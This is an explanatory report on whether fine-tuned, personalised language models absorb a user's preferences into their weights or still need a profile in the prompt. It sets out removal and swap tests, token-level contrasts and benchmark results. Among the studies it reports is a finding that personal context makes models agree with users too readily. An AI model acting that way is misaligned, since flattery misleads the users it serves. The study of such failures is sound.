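# Whether personalised language models absorb user preferences or still need them in the prompt

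## What it means for a model to absorb a user's preference

Personalising a language model means fitting its answers to one user instead of to users in general. To write an answer, a language model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text (a token), picks one, appends it and repeats. Those probabilities depend on the numbers stored inside the model and on the text it receives. Either can carry a user's preference, and someone who sees only the answers often cannot tell which one does.

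Three systems can each give a user the short, informal answers she wants. The first adds to each of her requests a hidden note that she likes brief, casual replies. The second starts every conversation in a long-winded stock style, but adapts for the rest of that conversation once she writes "shorter, please, and less formal". For the third, engineers trained a copy of the model on several hundred replies she had liked, so it needs neither a note nor a correction. A few minutes into a conversation the three look alike, but they behave differently if somebody deletes the note, she starts a new conversation, or she decides she wants long answers after all.

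### Weights, prompts and adapters

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training sets and that normally stay fixed while people use the model. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers: the latest message, the conversation so far and, in most products, a system prompt, which the operator puts ahead of the conversation. The Claude apps open every conversation with one, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. The user's complaint about long answers also becomes part of the prompt once she sends it. It works much like the hidden note, except that she wrote it herself and it drops out of the prompt when the conversation ends.

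Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples, adjusting its weights to make the behaviour in those examples more likely. An adapter is a small set of trained weight changes added to a fixed model, which an operator can attach, scale or remove. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which saves space by storing the change to each large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) lists LoRA among the ways to adapt a model to one user with fewer resources than full fine-tuning, and contrasts it with methods that put the user's preferences or history in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. Gârbacea expects the two approaches to work best together, with prompts for the immediate situation and training for stable, long-term preferences.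 She also argues that prompts can steer surface behaviour but do not easily reshape the underlying reasoning, which training changes more deeply. This is plausible, but she cites no experiment to support it.

Most fine-tuning on human preferences pools the judgements of many people. In Gârbacea's example, 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, so a model trained on the average gives direct answers. If all users share one set of weights, the model cannot be brief for one and expansive for another unless something in the request indicates who is asking. To absorb an individual's preference, a system therefore needs weights specific to that user, usually an adapter, or at least some signal that identifies them.

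If most of the raters had also liked short answers, the shared model would have suited our user before any personalisation. Short answers without her profile in the prompt are therefore evidence that training on her preferences changed the model only if it gave longer ones before that training.

In this report, a model absorbs, or internalises, a user's preference when the preference is stored in its weights, so that the model acts on it even when the prompt does not mention it. The model does not have to understand the preference or care about it to meet this definition.

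### Two meanings of "persona"

Researchers use the word "persona" for two different things. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, use it for a description of the user that they put in the prompt so that the model can tailor its advice. Such a description is a user profile, which can consist of stated preferences, a summary, or past messages. Elsewhere, "persona" means an assistant character, which is a role or personality that the model speaks as, such as a gruff librarian or the even-tempered helper that a company ships as its product.

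An assistant character and a user profile can lead a model to give the same response. A gruff librarian character gives short answers, and so does a polite assistant whose user has asked for them. But a character description usually specifies the behaviour directly, while a profile often contains only facts about the user, from which the model has to infer what would suit her. For example, knowing that the user is a nurse on night shifts doesn't tell the model how long its answers should be. Some of the most thorough experiments on what training leaves in the weights used assistant characters, so applying their results to user preferences requires justification.

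### The question in symbols

Write x for the request, c for the user profile and y for an answer. The model assigns each possible answer a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens in turn:

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|x, y₁) · p(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

A model's answers y to a question x follow the distribution p(y|x) when the user's profile c is not in the prompt, and p(y|x,c) when it is. Whether a model trained to suit the user has absorbed their preference depends on how these two distributions compare.

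A model that has fully absorbed a user's preference meets two conditions. First, p(y|x) is good, meaning that the model answers as the user would like when the prompt contains only the question. This could be judged by the user's own ratings, or by comparison with the answers the model gave before training, when the profile was in its prompt. Second, p(y|x,c) is equal or very close to p(y|x), because adding the profile back to the prompt should change nothing if the preference is wholly in the weights.

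The usual measure of closeness is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), which expresses how far one probability distribution departs from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The sum runs over all answers y. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value. Suppose for simplicity that every answer is either short or long. Before training, the model gives short answers 90% of the time with the profile and 50% without it. The divergence of the first distribution from the second is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. After training, the model gives short answers 88% of the time without the profile and still 90% with it, and the divergence drops to about 0.002. A real model has too many possible answers to sum over, so researchers typically sample some and compare the two distributions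 token by token along them.

A low divergence is no sign of quality. A model that gives long, stiff answers whether or not it has the profile scores a perfect zero. A high one need not mean that the user would notice anything, either, since the measure counts every difference in wording. So the two demands need separate checks, and a model can meet either without the other. The figures in this table are invented, like those above:

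| Model | Short answers without the profile | Short answers with the profile | Good without the profile? | Unchanged by the profile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies entirely on the profile | 50% | 90% | No | No |
| Has absorbed the preference | 90% | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| Has learned it, but overshoots when the profile returns | 90% | 100%, many of a single word | Yes | No |
| Ignores profiles | 50% | 50% | No | Yes |

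Testing only with the profile in the prompt gives 90% both for the model that relies on it entirely and for the model that has absorbed the preference. Such testing measures only p(y|x,c). The first demand is about p(y|x), and the second compares p(y|x) with p(y|x,c), so neither can be checked this way. This is why the removal test takes the profile out, the swap test replaces it with another user's, and the return test puts it back after training that was meant to make it unnecessary.

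Real cases will mostly fall between the rows. A model may hold part of a preference in its weights and take the rest from the profile, or it may give short answers to the kinds of request it was trained on and long answers to others. The x in the formula stands for a range of requests, so a claim of absorption applies only to the range that someone has tested.

### How commercial assistants personalise

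ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all offered personalisation in late 2026, and the mechanisms their makers document supply text to the model along with the user's request. The simplest is the custom instruction, in which a ChatGPT user writes down what the model should take into account in all their chats. The limit is 1,500 characters on the free plan and 5,000 on most paid ones. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* refers developers who want a similar effect to system messages, which suggests that custom instructions work in much the same way.

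Memory features write the user's profile automatically. ChatGPT draws on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, but it looks for relevant material only when that is likely to improve an answer, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that keeps the material current, so that a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one. Claude stores its memories as short files sorted by topic. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that users can open and edit these files, and that a correction carries over to every later conversation. Gemini analyses the prompt alongside any custom instructions, past chats or app data that seem helpful, according to Google's *Personal Intelligence*.

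The engineering problem is selecting what goes in the prompt. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, notes that a user's emails and photos often exceed Gemini's window of one million tokens by orders of magnitude, so Google has to pick out and condense what matters for each request, a step it calls context packing. The known faults he lists illustrate what can go wrong with a preference held in text. A user who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary of coffee shops. Another tells the model that he doesn't usually eat steak and a week later gets a steakhouse recommendation.

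The companies also train on what users write, but their stated aim is to teach models to use personal information, not to absorb it. For personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if a setting, separate from the memory controls, allows it. One use it gives for custom instructions is teaching the model to adapt to them without overdoing it. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) describes Gemini finding his licence plate number in a photo, and explains that Google trains the system to locate such a number on request, not to learn it. Training of this sort makes a model better at using c. If it works, p(y|x,c) and p(y|x) move further apart, which is the opposite of absorption. This doesn't rule out an assistant that keeps separate weights for each user, but the documented features don't need them.

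Users can compare answers with and without personal context. Google's help pages describe an option to regenerate a Gemini answer without personalisation, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a memory switch for a single chat. OpenAI published pairs of answers with and without memory when it announced its new memory system. Asked to plan a few free days in Singapore, ChatGPT without memory proposed Marina Bay, Chinatown and a choice of gardens or beach. With memory, it gave a full day to the wildlife parks, recommended restaurants with reservations and real tables, and told the user to choose a hotel with strong air conditioning. OpenAI chose the examples, so they are weak evidence of how often memory helps, but they show the model acting on a preference when it had the context and missing it when it didn't.

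Comparing Gemini's answers with personalisation on and off is a slightly rough controlled test. If a user turns personalisation off halfway through a chat, the model can still use the earlier part of that chat, including anything she said about how she likes her answers.

### A longitudinal study of preferences held in the prompt

Research on how personalisation affects people calls for the same caution about where a preference is stored. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 participants talk to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. A control group used a model that kept nothing from one day to the next. A second group used a model whose system prompt contained a running summary of their earlier sessions, which the researchers regenerated each night. A third group used a model whose system prompt contained a description that Gemini 3.1 Pro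 had written from a long intake survey, with the scores turned into phrases, so a 4 out of 5 might become "often stays on task".

Participants in both personalised groups rated the model as more personalised than the control group did, by 0.67 standard deviations with the running summary and 0.79 with the survey description. People in all three groups felt closer to the model as the days went by, at about the same rate. Other effects depended on the method of personalisation. Participants with the running summary disclosed personal information at a faster-growing rate, while participants with the survey description ended the study more comfortable than the control group about asking human experts for advice.

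All of these findings concern preferences and facts held in context. The model's weights were the same for every participant, and Akbulut and colleagues define personalisation as something that happens when the model answers, without training on the user's information. Whether a model fine-tuned on each participant would have had the same effects is an open question. There is some reason to expect a difference, because Akbulut and colleagues cite work by Kirk and colleagues (2026) in which users preferred the answers of models fine-tuned on user preference data to those of models with the user's details in the system prompt. But that result only shows which answers users liked, and users can prefer the answers of a model that meets neither demand for full absorption.

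After the study's first session, both personalised groups reported being less inclined than the control group to take the model's advice, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. The running summary in one group's prompt was still empty that day, but the prompt did contain instructions on how to personalise, which the authors suggest may explain the gap. A profile in a system prompt usually comes with such instructions, so an experimenter comparing a model with and without the profile has to decide whether to remove them too.

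## Testing a model by removing or swapping the user profile

When engineers have trained a model on one user's preferences, a removal test needs four scores, because they have to test the model they started from as well, with and without the profile. Let the score be the percentage of answers that suit our user, who likes them short and informal. The figures in this table are invented:

| Model | Without the profile | With the profile | Retained share |
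|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 70 | – |
| Tuned model A | 42 | 80 | 7% |
| Tuned model B | 78 | 80 | 127% |

Both tuned models score 80 with her profile, but without it A drops to 42 and B only to 78. The retained share is the gain a tuned model keeps without the profile, divided by the gain the profile gave the untrained model:

retained share = (tuned without − untrained without) / (untrained with − untrained without)

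For A, this share is (42 − 40) / (70 − 40), or about 7%. Training made A better at using the profile, which now raises its score to 80 instead of 70, but stored almost nothing that helps when the profile is missing. For B, the share is (78 − 40) / (70 − 40), or about 127%. A share above 100% means that training improved the answers without a profile by more than the profile had improved the untrained model's answers. This may be because several hundred replies she liked carry more information about her taste than a one-line note, or because training made B's answers better for everyone. A third model, trained the same way on another user's replies, would help distinguish these explanations. If it also scored 78 on our user's requests, B's gain would be no evidence that it had learned anything specific to her.

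The retained share isn't an established metric, and it should never replace the scores used to calculate it. If the profile had raised the untrained model's score only from 40 to 43, a tuned model scoring 46 without it would have a retained share of 200%, and a few answers could account for the whole difference. The ratio also leaves out the tuned model's score with the profile. A model that scores 78 without the profile and 60 with it has the same share as B, even though restoring the profile lowers its score, which is the problem the return test is meant to detect.

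If the prompt also tells the model to adapt to the profile, deleting both the profile and the instruction measures their combined effect, while deleting only the profile leaves an instruction that refers to missing text. Model A may also never have seen a request without a profile during training, so its result of 42 may partly reflect an unfamiliar kind of prompt. Replacing the profile with neutral text of similar length helps check for this.

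### Putting an opposite profile in the prompt

A swap test is clearest when the new profile states the opposite preference, because a user chosen at random may share the original one. If B has learned from our user's replies to be brief, it is given the profile of someone who wants long, formal explanations. Long answers would mean that B follows the prompt over its training when the two conflict, and short answers would mean the reverse.

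If B gives long answers, it may still have absorbed a preference for brevity, because it could be brief by default and expansive on request. Short answers would not prove absorption either, since a model that ignores profiles and was already brief before training would also give them. The swap test is therefore most informative after a removal test has shown that the weights contain something for the prompt to override. Experimenters can also keep the prompt the same and attach a different user's adapter.

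Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench Pro*, ran a swap test with the necessary controls, but on a judge instead of an assistant. They trained the judge model to predict which of two answers a given user would prefer, and gave it a profile with seven parts, including age, education, region and how heavily the person uses AI. They then changed only the profile. A placebo with no meaningful content changed the judge's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while reversing all seven parts changed it by 7.26. Where the two answers differed mainly in style, the reversal changed accuracy by 17.36 points, and changing the user's expertise alone changed it by 10.96. Region had essentially no effect.

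Any extra text can change a model's output, but the placebo had only a tiny effect here, so the judge was probably responding to the content of the profile. It is less clear whether the judge drew the right conclusions from that content. A stricter test, which used 258 pairs to check whether the judge's choices matched users' technical proficiency, found no significant effect.

### The same comparison, token by token

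Counting suitable answers is a coarse way to detect a profile's influence. A finer one is to take a fixed answer y and compute how much more probable the profile makes it:

log p(y|x,c) − log p(y|x)

Suppose the log-probability of a short reply is −6 with the profile and −9 without it. The difference is 3, so the profile makes the reply about 20 times as likely (e³ ≈ 20). If the tuned model gives −6 and −6.2, the difference is 0.2, and the profile makes the reply only about 1.2 times as likely. The average difference over replies the model writes with the profile is the KL divergence of p(y|x,c) from p(y|x). A reply's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so an experimenter can also see which words the profile affects.

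He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Context Steering*, turned the difference into a dial. They run the same model twice for each token, once with the context and once without, and add a multiple λ of the difference to the ordinary score:

new score = log p(with context) + λ · [log p(with context) − log p(without context)]

They then rescale the probabilities so that they sum to one. At λ = 0 this is the ordinary model with the context in its prompt. At λ = −1 the context has no effect, and values above 0 exaggerate its effect. They asked Llama 2, a small model released by Meta in 2023, to explain Newton's second law with the context "I am a toddler." At −1 it gave the formula F = ma and an example with two cars. At 0 it described a secret code and a toy car, and at 3 it added stage directions about bouncing the toddler on a knee.

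In a user study, 15 people each read 70 film descriptions written for fans of a mismatched genre, such as *Blade Runner 2049* for someone who likes comedies. Their ratings of how personalised the text was rose with λ (a rank correlation of 0.67). They didn't rate how much they liked the text, and the contrast can't measure that either. It measures only how much more likely the profile made an answer, whether that answer is better or embarrassing.

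There is a subtler problem, which He and colleagues illustrate with a user who mentions being weak in science and mathematics. That context makes simple explanations more likely, but it also makes any talk of science more likely, because it has brought the subject up. They suggest contrasting it with the opposite context, "I am of high STEM proficiency", so that the shared subject cancels out:

log p(y|x,c₊) − log p(y|x,c₋)

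This is the swap test applied to individual tokens. Their experiments used models with no training on individual users, but the calculation can also be applied to models with such training. An experimenter with access to a model's log-probabilities could compute both contrasts before and after tuning. A fall in the first would be consistent with absorption, provided that the preferred answers had become more likely without the profile. If those answers had instead become less likely with the profile, the model would have learned to ignore profiles.

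### Profiles that the model obeys but doesn't need

A user whose profile asks for clear, friendly answers will get them from most assistants whether or not they read it. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a profile overlaps with a model's default behaviour in this way, though for assistant characters rather than users. They stopped 40 stories partway through and had six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, play the characters from there. They then examined 3,846 moments when a character made a consequential choice.

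For each choice, they recorded the kinds of action the character description called for, the action the character took, and the action the model produced at the same moment without the description. In that last condition, the prompt kept the character's name, location and factual memories, so the model still had information about the situation and lost only the personality, relationships and goals. A judge model, which was not told which condition an action came from, sorted each action into one of five levels of forcefulness, with giving way as the lowest and threats, theft or deception as the highest.

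Depending on the model, the characters acted within their descriptions at 80% to 86% of the 2,824 choices in the main analysis. They both followed the description and acted at a different level than they did without it in 7% of choices for Gemini and 16% to 18% for the other five models. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the share of choices where the model followed the description without apparently needing it, which is 69% for GPT-5.5 (86% minus 17%). Two actions at the same level can still differ in ways that matter to the story, so the second figure may understate the description's influence.

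Gemini's low figure is partly due to its defaults, which already fitted the descriptions more often than the other models' defaults did. But when the default and the description disagreed, the description determined Gemini's action only 36% of the time, compared with 54% to 68% for the other models. So a low figure can mean that a model had little to change, that it changed little when it should have, or both. Recording all three actions shows which explanation applies.

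Asking the model about its character was a poor substitute for removing the character description and checking whether its choices changed. In one story, a character named Isolde places her own supremacy above any moral restraint. The model playing her affirmed this in every interview during the story and scored 100 out of 100 for her traits. Yet at a point where the description called for force, it chose to back down, just as it did without the description. Across 546 pairings of character and model, interview scores had almost no positive relationship with how often the description changed a choice. By the same reasoning, a model that can recite a user's preferences may still be answering as it would for anybody.

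The removal test should use preferences that the untrained model does not already satisfy. Otherwise, averaging the results will hide the few requests that could distinguish the two tuned models. Zhang and colleagues do not settle whether fine-tuning would shift the defaults that limited their characters.

### Stereotypes that pass for knowledge of the user

A model can also match a user's preferences by guessing them from the kind of person she appears to be. *PersonaMem-v2*, a benchmark by Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), separates preferences that fit a stereotype from those that go against it. Its 1,000 simulated users mostly reveal their preferences in passing, for instance by asking for help with an email that mentions what they eat. To label each preference, the researchers showed a model only that preference and had it guess what kind of person held it. They counted the preference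 as stereotypical if the guess resembled the actual user and anti-stereotypical if it was close to the opposite.

Six OpenAI models released in 2025 answered correctly 48.9% of the time when the preference was stereotypical, 41.6% when it was neutral and 33.0% when it was anti-stereotypical. Random guessing would get 25% on the four-option multiple-choice questions. All the users had revealed their preferences in the conversation history, so a model that relied only on that evidence should have done about equally well on each type. The models therefore probably got some answers right by relying on stereotypes about people like the user rather than on what the user had revealed.

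The benchmark already includes a kind of removal test to exclude questions that give away their own answers. It keeps a question only if a model can't answer it correctly without the conversation history, and only about 30% of the generated questions pass this and the other checks. The test can't rule out answers based on stereotypes, because the history also reveals a person's age, job or background, and deleting it removes those clues along with the preference. The models also had trouble telling whose preference they were reading about. Accuracy was 42.1% for the user's own preferences but 17.5% when the task was to distinguish someone else's preferences from the user's.

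*APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), a benchmark for style preferences, assigns preferences at random so that stereotypes do not help predict them. Each simulated user writes in a certain manner, and a hidden table links that manner to a preferred style of answer. Enthusiastic users might prefer persuasive answers in one run and dislike them in another. A system can learn the link only from feedback on training users, and then has to recognise the manner in a new user's past messages.

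In symbols, a vector **a** describes the user's manner, a random matrix C turns it into preferences, and J measures how far an answer y has each style. The reward is

r = Σ (C**a**)ⱼ · Jⱼ(y)

where the sum runs over the styles j. The entries of C average zero and are independent of the user, the request and the answer of a model that hasn't seen the user's history. Each term in that model's expected reward is then the average of an entry of C, which is zero, multiplied by some other quantity. The expected reward is zero even if the judge has a strong liking for long or formal answers, because across runs the simulated users are as likely to dislike a style as to like it.

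On this benchmark, using a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, a method that guesses the user's preferred style from their history and writes it into the prompt beat the unpersonalised model 1.79 times for every loss. Telling the model the correct style raised the ratio to 2.88, so most of the difficulty seems to lie in working out what the user wants. Random preferences make the benchmark less realistic, because some regularities in preferences are useful and a system gets no credit here for using them sensibly. This limitation is acceptable for testing whether a model has learned something about a particular user.

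### When the profile makes answers worse

The retained share assumes that the profile helps the untrained model. Hong and colleagues found that it often doesn't. They gave seven assistants 1,000 requests derived from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant, once with the user's seven-part profile and once without. Their trained judge compared the two answers, sometimes with access to the profile.

When the judge had no profile, it preferred the answer written without a profile in 62.5% of comparisons. When it had the user's true profile, it preferred that answer in 54.8%, so the personalised answers still lost slightly more often than they won. Replacing the true profile with a scrambled one that did not match the user removed 57% of this 7.7-point drop. The rest of the drop remained, so an experimenter without this control would have overestimated how well the answers fitted individuals.

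Results varied widely between user groups and between assistants. With the true profile, the judge preferred personalised answers in 62.8% of comparisons for users who often give feedback, but in only 39.5% for users who give none. GPT-5.5 was the only assistant whose personalised answers won in every group. It was also the only one that didn't systematically shorten its answers when given a profile, and the judge tended to prefer personalised answers less often from assistants that shortened them more. The profiles contained broad facts such as age and region rather than stated preferences, and several assistants may have treated these facts as a reason to simplify. Profiles that described what users wanted might have worked better.

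Personalised answers won about half the time on a user's opening request, but 41.2% of the time when there was earlier dialogue. The earlier messages probably gave the assistant some of the same information as the profile. Removing the profile mid-conversation can therefore make a model look less dependent on context than it is.

In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with four types of prompt: one with no information about the user, one with a profile, one with retrieved memories, and one with both. They found that personal context led models to bring up irrelevant details, leave out useful options, and agree with the user too readily. Average scores on these problems worsened by 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7% respectively. The test was designed to provoke such failures, using memories that were close to the subject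 of the question but didn't help answer it, so the figures don't indicate how common the failures are in ordinary use. The four-way design is still worth copying, because removing a profile leaves user information in the prompt if a memory feature is still running.

If a profile lowers the untrained model's score from 40 to 36, the retained share has a negative denominator. A tuned model that scores 50 without the profile would then have retained −250% of the gain, which is meaningless. The four scores then have to be interpreted without the retained share. They may show that training produced a preference the profile did not convey, or that the profile was bad.

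### One user, described in six ways

The result of a removal or swap test also depends on how the prompt conveys who the user is. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) indicated the user's gender, age group or ethnicity to seven models in six different ways. Four of these used either a typical name or an explicit statement, placed in either the system prompt or the user's own message. The other two supplied an earlier conversation, either real or written by a model. The models then answered 1,666 questions on matters such as medical advice, salaries and personal disputes.

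The six cues gave similar results overall, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.96, but these correlations mostly reflect differences between questions. The cues' results differed more when groups of users were compared. Of 24 combinations of task and characteristic, a name in the system prompt led to significant differences between groups in only one, real conversation histories in nine, and an explicit statement in the user's message in 20. An experimenter who swapped a man's name for a woman's in the system prompt would therefore have concluded that the models hardly responded to gender, but might have concluded the opposite after swapping "I am a man" for "I am a woman" in the user's message.

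Weeber and colleagues suggest that models read an explicit statement as a request to take it into account. They also think that text in the user's message has more effect because it comes later, though they cite earlier work that found stronger bias from the system prompt. In many of their tasks, the cue ideally would not have changed the model's response, so a larger effect was not better. Tests of absorption would be safest if they described the user in several ways, including the way the finished product will, and checked whether the conclusion holds for each.

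### Model judges and simulated users

In most of these experiments, a language model judges which answers suit the user. For a preference as simple as brevity, a word count takes less computation and is harder to game. For tone or relevance, researchers need evidence that the judge agrees with people. Hong and colleagues tested judges on 800 choices that real users had made between two answers. Human annotators picked the user's choice 82.7% of the time. The best of 18 general-purpose models picked it 65.3% of the time without a profile, and the specially trained judge 76.9%.

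The general-purpose judges did worst on pairs of answers that differed in style, averaging 53.6%, only slightly better than chance. Adding the user's profile improved all 19 judges on those pairs, by 10.7 points on average. A judge in a removal test should therefore have the profile for every answer it scores, including those the assistant wrote without it. Otherwise it will tend to reward what people like in general. Showing the judge each pair in both orders also helps. Hong and colleagues did this after finding that reversing the order changed the verdict in 9.3% of comparisons.

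Judges can mistake a personal manner for a personalised answer. Spohn and colleagues told a model to act as if it knew the user well, without giving it any information about the user. A judge rating personalisation gave these answers an average of 1.78, compared with 0.81 for ordinary ones, though both scores are low. In a removal test, this bias would favour answers written with a profile, because they are more likely to mention the user's job or hobbies. The model would then seem more dependent on the profile than it is. Asking the judge about one specific quality at a time, such as how elaborate an answer is, makes this bias less likely.

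Tests that use simulated users have their own difficulties. In *PersonaMem-v2*, GPT-5 generated the conversations and checked the questions, and GPT-5-Chat graded the open-ended answers, including its own. A simulator may also write like a real user without reacting like one. Hong and colleagues compared simulated users with the real continuations of 150 conversations. Showing the simulator examples of real users' messages made its wording more realistic for 11 of 12 underlying models, but it improved the match with users' explicit feedback, such as likes and dislikes, for only three of the ten models the researchers could assess on this measure.

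Simulated users can also bias the removal test. If a researcher creates a user from a written profile, everything the simulated user wants is in that profile or follows from it, so a model with the same text in its prompt has almost everything it needs to work out the user's preferences. A real person's profile leaves out preferences she has never put into words, some of which her reactions to past answers may reveal. Tests with simulated users are therefore likely to overstate how much the profile helps and understate what a model could learn from training on a real person's behaviour.

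## Training with the user profile in the prompt

In the invented example above, tuned model A gave good answers only with the user's profile in the prompt. A common training method should produce this kind of model. Engineers collect preferences from many users, put each user's profile before that user's requests, and train one shared set of weights on all the data. The model gets better at fitting answers to profiles, but nothing in the procedure requires it to give good answers without them.

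### Why reading profiles pays better than remembering users

Suppose two users ask the same question and see the same two answers, one short and one long. Our user prefers the short answer and the other user prefers the long one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way to train on such pairs, compares how far training has raised the probability of each answer. Write y₊ for the answer the user preferred, y₋ for the other one, and p₀ for the model before training:

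m = β · [log (p(y₊|x,c) / p₀(y₊|x,c)) − log (p(y₋|x,c) / p₀(y₋|x,c))]

loss = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The margin m is positive if the model has moved towards the user's choice, and the constant β sets the scale. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average loss.

Without profiles, the model can't tell the two users' requests apart, so a margin of 2 for one user is a margin of −2 for the other. Their losses are 0.13 and 2.13, which average 1.13. The average is lowest when the margin is zero and both losses are 0.69, so the model does best by learning nothing from this pair. With profiles in the prompt, the margin can be 2 in each user's favour, and the average loss drops to 0.13. On questions where users disagree, the model can improve only by making its answer depend on the profile, c.

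A model trained with the profile in the prompt could still memorise each user's preferences and use the profile only to identify the user. But it is probably easier for the model to learn the general rule that a profile asking for brevity calls for short answers, because every user who wants brevity provides examples of that rule, while only a particular user's examples can teach the model her individual preferences. The model can also follow written requests to some extent before this training, so it has already partly learned the rule.

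Once the model uses profiles well, further training does little to make it memorise individual users. How strongly an example changes the weights depends on the slope of the loss, which has size 1 − σ(m), where m is the margin. This is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at 2 and 0.02 at 4. The remaining training signal comes mostly from preferences that the profile leaves out, where recognising the user would still help. Memorisation of individuals is therefore most likely when there are few users, many examples of each, and vague profiles. Preferences that all users share can still be absorbed into the weights, because no other user's examples cancel them. The same is true of one user's preferences in an adapter trained only for that user.

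### Descriptions inferred from single choices

Ordinary preference data records which answer people liked better, but not why, and it has no user profiles. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) filled this gap by having a 405-billion-parameter Llama model describe, in a sentence, a user who would prefer each answer. In one example, about taking brownies to a cake sale, most people chose a direct answer, which would suit someone who values simplicity. A practical person might prefer the rejected answer because it also covered packaging. When a judge model saw a description, it picked the answer the description was written for 91% of the time.

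The researchers then trained a much smaller Llama model to answer requests in a way that suits a given user description, a method called Persona Tailoring. They compared it with a model that had ordinary DPO training without descriptions but received them at test time. The comparison model told a sober user to hire a bartender and gave ten ideas to a user who wanted a short list. Persona Tailoring improved personalisation by 66% on average for the less common needs that the larger Llama model had inferred from rejected answers. Eight people also wrote 144 descriptions of their own and rated Persona Tailoring's answers as better suited to their stated needs than the comparison model's.

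This training can't teach the model to remember individual users, because Llama inferred each description from one pair of answers and no user identity links the examples. Balepur and colleagues also gave both models the description when comparing them, so the results concern only p(y|x,c). The results are good evidence that models can learn to use profiles better, and that ordinary preference training doesn't teach this well.

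The descriptions give an idea of what a model trained without them would absorb into its weights. In one set of advice questions, words like "meticulous" were typical of descriptions inferred from the chosen answers, while "concise" and "to-the-point" were typical of those inferred from the rejected ones. A model trained on these choices alone would probably favour thoroughness, and a user who prefers short answers would have to keep asking for them.

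### An ID tag compared with a description

*WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing memory, because its 50 users recur throughout training. All are famous people, such as Bernie Sanders and Serena Williams. GPT-4 predicted which of two answers each person would prefer, and human annotators agreed with its predictions 78% of the time on a sample of five people. Each person had 100 pairs of answers for training and 100 for testing. Half of the pairs answered questions that the person in particular might ask, and half answered divergent questions, on which people with different diets, politics or religions would want different answers.

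The researchers trained one shared adapter for Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and repeated the training with different text in front of each request. One version used an ID tag, a meaningless string unique to each person. Others used two examples of answers the person had preferred, a description that Zephyr inferred from such examples, or a description that GPT-4 wrote after learning the person's name. The model has to store a person's preferences in its weights if the prompt includes only a tag, but not if it includes a good description.

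The table shows the share of test pairs in which the model assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer than to the other one. Random guessing would score 0.50. "Seen" people were in the training data, though their test questions were new. "Unseen" people were absent from the training data. Ministral is a second open model, with 8 billion parameters.

| Text before the request | Zephyr, seen | Zephyr, unseen | Ministral, seen | Ministral, unseen |
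|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| ID tag | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Example preferences | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Inferred description | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Description by GPT-4, given the name | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The tag barely helped, even for people whose preferences were in the training data. The best description raised Zephyr's score by 0.11, both for these people and for people the model had not trained on. Each score had a spread of about 0.05, so a difference of 0.01 means very little. The models had learned to use descriptions but had retained almost nothing about the people described.

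Weights can still hold such preferences. When Tang and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each person on the same 100 pairs, it learned that person's preferences well without any text in the prompt. But they trained the separate adapters for ten passes over each person's pairs, and the shared one for only two passes at a quarter of the learning rate. More training might have made the tags more useful. The experiment shows that a shared model can use a description much more easily than a tag, but it doesn't rule out that a tag could work.

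A person's name worked about as well as GPT-4's description. A name contains no preferences either, so the model presumably used what it had learned about the person in earlier training. This complicates the removal test, because deleting "Serena Williams" from the prompt would make the answers less personal even though the relevant knowledge was already in the weights and the name only retrieved it. The name of a user who isn't famous is no better than a tag, though tags might have worked the same way as famous names if they had appeared in the training data as often.

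Removing the profile returned the shared model to the baseline, even for people in its training data. Tang and colleagues conclude that all the personalisation came from the profile. But removing the profile also removes any sign of who is asking, so even a model that had learned every user's preferences would fail this test. A fairer test would train the model with both a tag identifying the user and a profile, then remove only the profile.

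In the swap test, giving the model another person's description lowered the score considerably on divergent questions, as expected if the model uses the description's content. It made little difference on people's own questions, and overall a wrong description was better than none. Tang and colleagues attribute this partly to preferences that people share and partly to the instruction that came with the description, which told the model to cater to the person. Because that instruction was the same for everybody, the model may have learned to associate it with improvements that would have suited anyone.

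The quality of the description mattered too. Zephyr inferred a historian called Sarah Johnson from the answers that Ian McKellen would supposedly prefer. Descriptions also hurt the model before training. In a separate comparison of written answers, Zephyr's answers with a description beat its answers without one only 45% of the time. After training, they won 68% of the time. This comparison used people outside the training data, so the change must reflect better use of descriptions in general.

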